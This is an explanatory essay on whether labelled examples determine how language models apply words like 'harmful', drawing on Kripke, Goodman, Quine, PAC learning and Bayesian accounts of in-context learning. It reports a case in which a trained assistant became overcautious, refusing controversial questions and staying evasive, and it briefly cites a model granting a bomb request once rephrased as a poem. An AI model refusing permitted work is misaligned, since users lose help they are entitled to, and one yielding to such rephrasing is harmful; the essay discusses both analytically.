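# Do labelled examples fix how language models use concepts?

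## What does it mean for examples to fix the use of a word?

Language models are programs that produce text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers want these models to refuse harmful requests, give helpful answers and stay honest, so a model has to apply the words "harmful", "helpful" and "honest" to cases it has not been shown. Developers sometimes write definitions, but they teach largely by example. A person, or often another model, labels requests and answers, and the model learns from these labelled examples. Philosophers of language have long asked whether examples settle how a learner will use a word afterwards, or how it ought to, and the question also has practical importance for AI safety.

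Suppose a teacher has labelled the first six requests in this table and the model then meets the seventh.

| Request | Teacher's label | Likely to cause injury? | Mentions a weapon? | Asks for instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I build a bomb to set off in a crowd? | harmful | yes | yes | yes |
| Give me the steps for smuggling a knife into a prison fight. | harmful | yes | yes | yes |
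| Explain how to turn a starting pistol into a gun for a robbery. | harmful | yes | yes | yes |
| Which river runs through Vienna? | harmless | no | no | no |
| Write a birthday poem for my aunt. | harmless | no | no | no |
| Is "irregardless" a word? | harmless | no | no | no |
| How do I clean my grandfather's hunting rifle? | none yet | no | yes | yes |

Three rules fit all six labels. A request might count as harmful because it mentions a weapon, because it asks for instructions, or because answering it is likely to lead to injury. The teacher presumably had injury in mind, but nothing in the labels shows this. The question about the rifle is harmless under the injury rule but harmful under the other two. An eighth request, such as "Who invented the crossbow?", would distinguish those two, because it mentions a weapon but doesn't ask for instructions. The two wrong rules also classify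 some harmful requests as harmless. For example, "Write a message that will talk my diabetic brother out of taking his insulin" mentions no weapon and asks for no instructions.

A learner's concept of "harmful" is whatever it applies when it sorts requests under that word, whether or not it is right by some standard. The word's extension is every request, seen or unseen, to which it applies, so the injury rule and the weapon rule have different extensions even though they agree on six requests. The intended use is how the teacher wants the word applied, including to requests the teacher has never considered, and the learned use is how the model applies it after learning. Several rules fit the labels but disagree on other requests, so the labels underdetermine the rule. The rifle question is a disambiguating case because the injury and weapon rules disagree on it. A learner's inductive bias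 is its tendency towards one fitting rule over another before the examples decide between them. For example, a program that counts words tends towards the weapon rule, while a person who knows what bombs do tends towards the injury rule.

### Three senses of "fix"

Examples might fix the use of a word by ruling out every rule but one. The six labels leave 64. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible kinds of request, and the teacher has labelled only two of them, the kind with every feature and the kind with none. Each of the other six kinds could go either way, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the labels. Labelling a thousand more bomb requests and birthday poems would leave all 64 in place, while one label on the rifle question would cut them to 32. Six more labels, one for each remaining kind, would leave a single rule, but only because the table allows just three features. Real requests have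 no such short list of features, and according to Saul Kripke's sceptical argument about rule-following, which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies to language models, no finite record of use excludes every rival rule.

In a more practical sense, examples fix a use when they reliably lead a particular learner to the intended rule, even if other rules also fit the examples. This depends on the learner, so the same six labels can succeed with one and fail with another. Some trained systems do learn something like the weapon rule. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for sorting safe from unsafe text, lists false alarms on prompts that used words such as "punish" and "burn it down" figuratively. With people, a handful of examples usually shows whether they have learned the intended rule. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language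 Models* (2025) explains that this is because people make systematic errors. Someone who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few poems expose the error. A few correct answers from a model are weaker evidence that it has learned the rule if models can go wrong in ways that people do not.

Examples can also set the standard by which later uses count as correct, as a metal bar in Paris once did for the metre. Predicting what a learner will do does not settle what it ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) makes the same distinction about meaning. Facts about a speaker's dispositions seem to concern what the speaker would do with a word, not what the speaker should do. Suppose the six labels always lead a model to the weapon rule. They have then fixed its learned use, but its answer about the rifle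 is still a mistake if the standard is what the teacher intended. But if the labels are the whole standard, the rifle question has no right answer until somebody labels the rifle.

Projects that collect labels differ on this last point, often without saying so. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) separates prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, labellers try to apply one belief set out in written guidelines, so a label can be wrong. In descriptive labelling, each labeller records their own view, so two opposed labels on the same request can both be accurate. One set of labels may therefore fail to fix the use of a word as a matter of logic, yet fix it for a given learner, and it may be unclear whether the labels fix the standard.

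### How developers supply the examples

Pretraining comes before any deliberate labelling. A language model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. During pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. When the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. The result is a "base model", which only continues text. Continuing text can require other skills, however. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which the model can only continue by using the method of long multiplication. The pretraining text also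 contains many uses of the word "harmful", although nobody is deliberately teaching the model that word at this stage.

Few-shot prompting puts a few labelled examples into the model's input without changing its weights, so the examples have an effect only while they are in the input. One would enter the six requests with their labels, add the rifle question, and let the model supply the missing label. A base model can do this because a label that fits the pattern is a likely continuation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes such a prompt in its instructions to labellers. The prompt lists film reviews, each followed by its sentiment, and leaves out the last sentiment. The examples can also be whole conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah mention an early assistant that consisted of a base model and a prompt with fourteen sample dialogues.

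In fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model further on a chosen set of examples, here requests paired with labels. This changes the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to give the labelled verdicts, and afterwards it needs no examples in its input. The set can be small. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) used 1,275 distinct prompts to fine-tune models to recognise harmful requests. Their labellers chose among "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful", but the researchers merged these four grades into two for training, so the training labels no longer showed whether a labeller had been uncertain.

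In preference labelling, people compare two cases instead of judging one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers talk to a model that offered two responses at each step. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then used its scores to train the assistant. A preference label records only which response is better or worse, not whether either one is harmful.

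The researchers wrote of "helpful" and "harmless" that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the resulting data, found that most workers took "harmful" to mean racist, violent or illegal, though some of the supposedly provocative prompts were as mild as a question about whether time flows only forward. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up project, reported that the workers also rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and that the assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. The assistant had learned to use "harmless" to mean something closer to "commits to nothing", which nobody intended.

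### Selecting a concept or creating one

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a teacher who points at a slab and says "slab" to a child who has no language yet. He calls this training rather than definition, because the child cannot yet ask what the thing is called. A pretrained model, by contrast, has already processed "harmful" and "fair" in a vast number of human sentences and has uses for them before it is given six labelled requests. The labels may therefore only select one of those uses or slightly change what it covers. If a company wanted "harmful" to cover any question about its unreleased products, the examples would have to create a new concept, because human text would contain no ready-made category that matched.

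There is a fair amount of evidence that language models contain moral distinctions before anyone gives them labelled examples. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of seven base models for five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). For each concern, they subtracted a model's average activity on contrasting scenarios from its average on scenarios about that concern, and treated the difference as a direction. In all 35 pairings of model and concern, Reddit posts that people had labelled with the concern lay further along this direction than comparison material. Later training changed the strength of these separations (care grew in one Llama model, all five shrank in one Qwen model) but did not introduce them. Some of the separations are small, though, and the researchers measured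 each at the layer where it was widest. The existence of these distinctions also does not mean that their borders fall where a teacher would put them.

The moral distinctions a model learns in pretraining also involve more than vocabulary. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tracked a small model, OLMo-2 1B, through early pretraining using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. The probes detected differences that depended on a single morally loaded word after about 1,000 training steps, and differences that depended on how words combine after about 5,000. In the hardest test, where the same words appeared in swapped roles, the probe still scored 0.85, compared with 0.57 from the words alone. So even a small base model represents more than a list of bad words, which gives labels for "harmful" a more suitable concept to attach to.

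It is less clear how later training uses what a model learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for character traits, taken from early in pretraining, still steer the finished assistant, and concluded that later training brings out such traits more than it creates them. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that a model learned facts fastest in fine-tuning when it already partly knew them, although those facts were code numbers for medical terms, which are very different from a concept like fairness. Marks and colleagues also think that models mostly reuse concepts from pretraining, but they warn that reused concepts may be easier for researchers to find than new ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions for measuring whether fine-tuning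 teaches a model something new or elicits what it already knows, so the question can be tested on any particular fine-tuned model.

An inherited concept can also be the wrong one. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that, in three families of models, a sentence's internal score for moral goodness correlated with its score for good grammar and, on other sentences, with its score for economic value. Both base and tuned models showed this. So although selecting among uses the model already has requires fewer examples, it does not remove underdetermination. Those uses might include "likely to injure someone" and "the sort of thing a website's filter blocks", and the six requests do not determine which one the model adopts.

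### Why "harmful" is harder than "cat"

A vet can settle a disagreement over whether an animal is a cat, but there is no such test for "harmful" or "fair", so a doubtful label can only be checked against more verdicts. Context also makes the labels harder to give. A worried parent and a poisoner could ask the same question about the lethal dose of a painkiller. Ferrao and colleagues note that malicious requests can be disguised as fiction or role-play, while innocent ones can contain alarming words, so the verdict often depends on a purpose the text does not show.

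They also measured how much people agree. They picked prompts to which their own classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, and had people label them again. Agreement among the labellers was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the new labels matched the dataset's original ones on 72% of prompts. Because these prompts were chosen to be hard, the figures overstate how much people disagree about ordinary requests. But rival rules tend to give different answers on hard prompts, and a teacher most needs the labels to be right there.

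Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to separate several causes of this kind of disagreement in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. Some labellers misread the task, for instance by judging the user's question instead of the model's answer. Some face an unclear policy, such as a ban on offensive language that leaves open whether a teacher may quote it in class. Others understand the policy but hold different values. The researchers treat each labeller as having a private rule that classifies any text as "safe" or "unsafe". They approximate this rule from the labels alone, using 483 features that record only what a text contains, such as the mention of a weapon. Each labeller's rule determines how much that mention counts towards "unsafe". For labels produced by language models, the approximations were right more than 80% of the time.

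Better instructions can correct a misreading, and a clearer policy can close some gaps, but Oesterling and colleagues observe that clarifying a policy often means taking a side. When the teachers differ in values, they have no single intended use for the examples to convey. Developers usually settle such cases by majority vote, and the resulting labels may not match any individual teacher's use of the word.

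## Can a finite set of examples determine a rule?

Even if the teachers agree and every label they give is right, they can label only a finite number of examples, and the word has to cover requests that nobody has written yet. In section 185 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who trains a pupil to write number series and asks him to "add 2". The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists he went on in the same way. Perhaps he had learned "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4", which fits everything the teacher had seen him write.

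The teacher could explain the rule in words, but the pupil would have to apply those words, and he might interpret them as oddly as he did the examples. In section 201, Wittgenstein turns this into a paradox. Under some interpretation, "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). Every action would also conflict with the rule under another interpretation, so no action would count as correct. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule cannot just be a matter of interpreting it. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains that he instead connected rule-following with custom and training, in which people learn a rule by using it and having others correct them.

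*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) argues that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has proved him right, because computer scientists made progress when they stopped writing rules for words and turned to statistics. Machines can certainly learn to use "cat" without a stated rule, but it doesn't follow that the examples determine which use they learn.

### Plus and quus

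Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks into an argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He offered it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and scholars still dispute whether Wittgenstein would have accepted it. The argument applies to any speaker and any word, but Kripke used addition as his example because nobody doubts what the right answers are.

Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, so the choice of 57 doesn't matter. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5, given what you have always meant by "plus". According to the sceptic, you meant "quus":

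x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done fits both functions. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, and disputes only which function you meant by "plus" in the past.

The sceptic asks what fact made it true that you meant plus, not how you can be sure that you did. You are granted a perfect memory and access to everything you ever did or thought, and you only have to point to the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two conditions on such a fact. It must distinguish addition from every rival, even for sums you have never considered. On Kripke's view, it must also show why you *ought* to answer 125, and not merely that you will. *Kripkenstein's Monster* (Lawson, 2025) describes Kripke as looking for something rule-like that can justify correct usage.

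The sceptic's doubt still applies if you reply that you learned a method, not a list of sums. Suppose that to add x and y, you count out x marbles, count out y more, push the heaps together and count the result. You have only ever counted a limited number of heaps, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" you meant "quount", which agrees with counting on all those heaps and gives 5 on certain larger ones. If you explain "count" by a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule too. A mental picture doesn't help either, because you could apply it in more than one way.

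Kripke's sceptic rejects about ten candidates for the fact that made it true that you meant plus in the past. If no fact did, none makes it true now, and the same goes for "green", "table" and "harmful". Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and it seems to defeat itself, since the sceptic's own words would mean nothing either. So the argument is more useful as a test for accounts of meaning, because a good account should show where the sceptic goes wrong.

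### Grue and gavagai

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from 1955, concerns prediction. Every emerald examined so far has been green. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) defines "grue" as green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, so every emerald examined so far has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same evidence, but they imply different colours from 2030 onwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning by induction therefore requires distinguishing predicates we can project onto new cases from predicates we can't.

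Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the vocabulary one starts with. To us, "grue" means green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and it looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue before 2030 and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", and would find "green" more complicated. In *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Speaks (2006) considers two possible faults in "grue" besides its reference to a time: the way one has to define it and the unnaturalness of the property.

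*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that the starting vocabulary matters less as learning problems become more complex, because translating a rule from one vocabulary into another usually lengthens it only modestly. This doesn't settle what colour emeralds will be in 2030. Nor does it rule out a grue-like rule for "harmful", such as "likely to injure somebody if sent before 2030, and likely to embarrass somebody if sent afterwards". Every correct label from before 2030 could fit that rule.

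In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine raised a problem about what a word refers to. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and a linguist studying the unknown language writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean attached rabbit parts or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing again won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first need to know which local expression means "the same as". Quine argued that the linguist could keep any of these translations of "gavagai" by adjusting the translations of expressions like that one.

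The three problems are therefore about different things. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes a word mean one thing rather than another. Goodman takes the meanings of "green" and "grue" as given and asks which pattern we should expect to continue. Quine asks what "Gavagai" refers to, even if the linguist knows exactly when the locals would say it.

The three problems also differ in whether a teacher could help by adding examples. The sum 68 + 57 separates plus from this particular quus, and an emerald in 2030 would separate green from grue, although a sceptic could then invent a new rival that fits the longer record. No yes-or-no verdict on a scene could separate rabbits from attached rabbit parts. Labelling has a milder version of Quine's problem. When someone marks an exchange "harmful", the label might apply to the user's question or to the model's answer. If every harmful question in the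 data has a harmful answer, the labels fit both readings. The developer can distinguish them by adding exchanges in which the model refuses a harmful question, because the two readings would give those exchanges different labels.

### Counting the rules that remain

"Quus" and "grue" are contrived, but rival rules that fit the same examples are very common. Adding a fourth yes-or-no feature to the earlier table of requests, such as whether the request mentions a child, gives 2⁴ = 16 kinds of request and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If ten of these kinds have labels, the other six don't, so 2⁶ = 64 rules still fit perfectly.

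Ten labels have eliminated 99.9% of the rules. But for each of the six unlabelled kinds, half of the 64 remaining rules give "harmful" and half give "harmless", so the labels alone are no evidence about those kinds.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, make the same count with bowls of oatmeal, which are tasty or not depending on their temperature, colour and smell. They then ask how well any prediction method could do. In the table with six unlabelled kinds, a learner has to guess six verdicts, and whatever it guesses, exactly one of the 64 surviving rules makes them all right and exactly one makes them all wrong. Averaged over the 64 rules, every learner gets three out of six right, the same as tossing a coin. This is a simple case of the "no-free-lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer. Wolpert took them to mean that all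 learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this goes too far. The average treats all the surviving rules as equally likely, and they point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, which we have no reason to assume. They think the theorems do show that no method can learn from data alone in every possible situation, so every such method has an inductive bias. They recommend treating many standard algorithms as having two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules, so that somebody has to choose the set and can be asked to defend the choice. Nobody writes down such a set for a language model. The model's biases come from its network design and its pretraining data, and a developer who adds six labels may not know what those biases are.

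### How many examples are enough?

Once there is a set of candidate rules, a modest number of examples can narrow it down a lot. Leslie Valiant founded the theory of this, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in 1984. Let H be the set of candidate rules and |H| the number of rules in it. The teacher draws cases at random and labels them using one of the rules in H. The learner then picks any rule in H that fits all the labels.

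The learner tolerates an error rate of ε on new cases. It also tolerates a probability δ that an unlucky draw of examples will leave it with a worse rule than that. The number of examples, m, is sufficient if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* gives a short proof. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random label with a probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with m independent labels with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the labels is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. The formula gives enough examples to bring this down to δ.

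Suppose H contains 2²⁰ rules, a little over a million, and ε and δ are both 0.05. Then ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Their sum divided by 0.05 is about 337.2, so 338 examples are enough. As a check, 0.95³³⁸ is about 3 in 100 million, and multiplying by a million rules gives a chance of at most about 3% that a bad rule survives. The number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of rules. With 2⁴⁰ rules, about a trillion, the learner would need only 277 more examples.

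This is consistent with the 64 rules that remained after ten labels. If H contains all 65,536 rules for the four-feature table, the formula gives 282 random examples, or about eighteen for each of the sixteen kinds of request. With that many, the learner can memorise the verdicts. A small H reduces the number of examples needed because it excludes most conceivable rules before the first example arrives. Each rule in a small H can also be described briefly, since 20 bits are enough to tell 2²⁰ rules apart. The theorem therefore gives some mathematical support to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses.

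An infinite H can work too, if its rules are limited in another way. Suppose each request has a risk score, and each rule marks as harmful the scores between a lower and an upper limit. There are infinitely many such rules, but none can mark a low score and a high score as harmful but not one in between. These rules can therefore label at most two scores in every possible way. This maximum is called the "VC dimension" of the set of rules, and a version of the theorem holds whenever it is finite.

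Two conditions limit what this can do for a word like "harmful": the right rule has to be in H, and the labels can't contradict each other. A program that only counts words has no rule about injury among its candidates, so if it fits the labels, it does so with some other rule. Modern language models are much less restricted. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, cite a proof that transformers, the type of network behind most of these models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but they note that this doesn't show a model can learn new rules. Moral particularists would doubt that any rule, in H or not, captures a word such as "fair". The second condition fails when teachers give contradictory labels to the same request, because no rule can fit them all.

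Even when the right rule is in H, the learner may be unable to find it. If modern cryptography is secure, no feasible computation could learn certain sets of rules from examples, even though each rule has a short description.

The theorem also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the examples. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* treats this as the theorem's most serious drawback, and compares the learner to a student who crams for an exam by solving last year's problems. If all the labelled requests are about bombs and birthday poems, the weapon rule passes Valiant's test perfectly as long as users keep asking about those two topics. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rule will work when hunters start using the assistant, or when someone searches for a harmful request unlike anything in the training data.

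Even when both conditions hold, the learned rule is only approximately correct. Suppose innocent questions about weapons make up 1% of requests, both in training and afterwards. A model that gets all of these wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 1%, well below the 5% limit that 338 examples were meant to guarantee. Lowering the limit to just under 1% would take about 1,700 examples, and no finite number can guarantee zero error. The formula also counts every mistake equally, while a developer may care most about the rare requests on which the intended rule and its rivals disagree.

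### Dispositions

Valiant's theorem assumes that the labels follow a rule. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that they follow that rule and not another, and a larger sample doesn't answer that question. The most discussed reply appeals to dispositions. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because it would break if something struck it. Similarly, perhaps you meant addition by "plus" because you would have said 125 if anyone had asked you for 68 + 57.

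The sceptic objects that dispositions are finite as well. Some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, and we can redefine "quus" to differ from "plus" only for those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Simon Blackburn's reply that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody can get it there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass. But you might need a brain the size of the universe to add those enormous numbers, and what you would do with such a brain tells us little about your present dispositions.

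Another objection is that dispositions cannot account for mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing some other function. As noted earlier, what a speaker would say can also differ from what she should say. Jared Warren has proposed counting only the answers that people give in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. But she might mean some quus-like function and answer wrongly even when clear-headed. Ruling that out apparently requires assuming that she means addition, which is what the proposal was supposed to explain.

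The dispositional view suits a trained model better in one respect. The length of the model's input is limited, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and its weights are fixed, so it assigns definite probabilities to its possible responses to each input. So in principle there is a complete list of how the model would apply "harmful", though it is far too long for anyone to produce. This list describes the model's learned use well, but it makes the problem of mistakes worse. If the list also sets the standard for correct use, the model that calls the rifle question harmful has made no mistake.

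Warren's normal conditions don't help much here. Suppose a model refuses a plain request for bomb instructions but grants the same request when it is written as a poem. One could say that the poem caused the model to misapply its concept of "harmful", or that the concept never covered poems. Calling the poem an abnormal condition already assumes the first description. Barman and colleagues raise a related problem. Training gives a model probabilities for contexts it has never encountered, much as a disposition covers untried cases, but nothing in those probabilities justifies assuming that new contexts will resemble the old ones.

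### Natural properties and primitive meanings

David Lewis argued in 1983 that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get large, while someone who follows quus has to do something different. On his view, some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really are alike. When a speaker's use of a word fits several properties, the word refers to the most natural of them, so "plus" means addition rather than quus, and "green" means green rather than grue.

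Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which candidate is the most natural. Carla Merino-Rajme has argued that naturalness can't explain why a speaker ought to give one answer rather than another.

If Lewis is right, the six labels on requests may have a correct interpretation even though nobody has considered the rifle. But that wouldn't make a model adopt it. A model's biases depend on its design and training, and an unnatural rule may be easier for it to learn. Naturalness also probably wouldn't favour the teacher's rule. Lewis's examples of perfectly natural properties are things like unit charge. "Likely to lead to injury" involves human bodies, people's plans and estimates of risk, and it isn't obviously more natural than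 "mentions a weapon".

Other philosophers hold that when a person means addition by "plus", this is a basic fact about them that doesn't consist in any other fact. Kripke called this view "desperate". He found it mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that already contains the answers to infinitely many sums. Colin McGinn objected that Kripke had simply assumed that meaning must reduce to something else.

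A basic fact of this sort about the teacher would at least supply a standard for the labels, because the teacher would have meant injury all along. But it would be little help in finding out what a model has learned. Boghossian has argued that if meaning is determinate, it can't depend entirely on facts that aren't themselves about meaning. If so, two models with identical weights and histories could in principle mean different things by "harmful", and no inspection of their weights or answers would reveal the difference.

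### Correction by a community

Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, accepts the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about Jones alone makes it true that he means plus. Other people are still entitled to say that he means plus when his answers agree with theirs often enough and his errors look like ordinary slips, unlike answering 5 to 68 + 57. This practice is useful because, for example, a customer who asks for five apples depends on the grocer counting in the same way. Whatever seems right to a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth will be right, because he has no community to correct him.

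The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Blackburn's reply that a community is finite too. Its members' combined answers fit both plus and some function that differs from it on numbers none of them will ever reach, and whatever seems right to all of them will be right. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argue that one person can have a practice, because regular repetition over time is enough. Among those who think meaning is social, some require a speaker to mean what the community means, while Claudine Verheggen requires only that the speaker has used words to communicate with others. George Wilson suggests that what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". This suits labelling quite well, because the question about the rifle might have no settled answer until people have dealt with questions like it.

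It is less clear whether a model can take part in such a practice once its weights stop changing. Barman and colleagues point out that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a machine can produce outputs that match a pattern without following a rule, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify one's performance.

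People can judge a frozen model's answers against a standard, as they do a pocket calculator's, and that is enough for the verdict on the rifle to count as a mistake. A user can also correct the model by explaining that cleaning a rifle is harmless, but like the examples in a few-shot prompt, the explanation has an effect only while it is in the model's input. For a lasting change, developers have to collect such corrections and train the model further, so the practice of correction extends over successive versions of the model.

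Even then, each correction is only one more labelled example. A community can judge each new case as it comes up, which gives "correct" a meaning that the original labels could not. But these judgments don't determine what the model will do with a request that nobody has checked. Barman and colleagues add that a practice settles which extension is correct without explaining what ability produces it.

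### Wittgenstein's remarks as advice for AI developers

Philosophers have also used Wittgenstein's remarks to suggest how developers should teach AI systems. They observe that people misinterpret one another's instructions too, and that when people do understand instructions the same way, it is largely because they share training, social groups and a culture. A person told to pack as many oranges as possible into a crate knows not to crush them, but a machine given only that instruction might. A developer could add a rule against crushing, or list everything else that matters about oranges, but every list has gaps, and people may expect different things from the same words.

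They propose showing a system how people carry out commands in many different situations, together with information about those people's psychology, social groups and culture. Alternatively, trainers could mark the system's own attempts as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The trainers wouldn't explain their marks, because the system could misinterpret an explanation as easily as the original command. Developers might also build separate systems for groups of people who follow instructions differently.

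This proposal has no experiments to support it yet, and the counting argument applies to it. A mark of "satisfactory" is a labelled example, so many different rules may fit the marks. Information about the trainers could help where their labels conflict, since a rule might then give different verdicts for different groups. But it also gives the system more features to build rules from. One more yes-or-no fact about the trainer would raise the number of possible rules in the four-feature table from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion.

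The proposal's proponents also acknowledge that it is limited, because people sometimes have no settled practice to copy. Suppose each player in a chess tournament has one minute per move, and one of them accidentally knocks over some pieces and has to put them back. The rules may not determine whether the time spent replacing them counts towards the minute. Until the organisers decide, a machine has no intended use to match.

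### Do people face the same problem?

People also learned "plus" and "harmful" from a finite number of cases. Boghossian observed that the sceptic's argument relies only on general features of content, so it applies to anything we say has content. If a finite history of use means that a model can't have learned a rule, then the people who taught it can't have learned one either, and they have no intended use for the model to depart from. The quus argument by itself therefore can't show that models lack something that people have.

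This objection seems right. Anyone who wants to treat machines differently needs a further premise, such as the claim in *Asymmetric Communication* that rule-following requires taking part in a social practice. Blackburn, Baker and Hacker would dispute that premise, at least if the practice has to include other people.

But the objection doesn't show that models and people will extend a rule in the same way. Nearly everyone who has learned to add says that 68 + 57 is 125, and in his solution Kripke takes this agreement as a brute fact about human beings. People have similar bodies and needs, tend to find the same patterns natural to continue, and correct one another throughout their lives. A network trained on text might continue the same patterns or different ones, depending on its inductive bias. Sceptical arguments can't settle which, but researchers can test that bias, as Barman and colleagues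 did by giving models longer sums than those in their training.

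## What do examples in a prompt teach a model?

Few-shot prompting is a convenient way to test a model's inductive bias, because the researcher controls every example and the model's weights don't change. It also poses a problem for the view that examples can create a concept, because the model has only the text of the prompt and the abilities it already has to work out how to use a new word. Researchers call this "in-context learning", though they disagree about how much learning takes place.

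### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give an influential account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They use the example of a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". Wikipedia biographies usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer from the first few words that the text is a biography. The same ability helps it complete the prompt, even though no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

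Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern behind a document a "concept", but "task" is a better word for what the examples in a prompt have in common. On their account, the model's prediction is

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | task, prompt) p(task | prompt) d(task)

The model averages the predictions for each possible task, giving more weight to tasks that are more probable given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, a task's weight is proportional to its prior probability, which comes from pretraining, multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that task.

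Suppose pretraining has left a model with only two ways to sort requests. It can sort them by likely injury, with a prior of 0.9, or by whether they mention a weapon, with a prior of 0.1. Each task gives a probability of 0.95 to the label its rule requires and 0.05 to the other label. The six labelled requests about bombs, knives, rivers and poems fit both rules, so the weights remain 0.9 and 0.1. The probability that the model will call the question about cleaning a rifle "harmful" is then

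0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14

Sixty more bomb requests would leave this figure at 0.14. But suppose the teacher wants the weapon rule and adds the rifle question with the label "harmful". That label is 19 times as probable under the weapon rule, so the rule's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.68. The model now labels another innocent question about a weapon "harmful" with probability 0.66. A second such example raises the rule's weight to 0.98 and the probability to 0.93.

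Five such examples would make even a rule with a prior of one in a million more probable than its rival, but no number of examples would do this for a rule with a prior of zero. Xie and colleagues assume that the task in the prompt is one the model could have met in pretraining, so on their account examples select a task and never create a new one.

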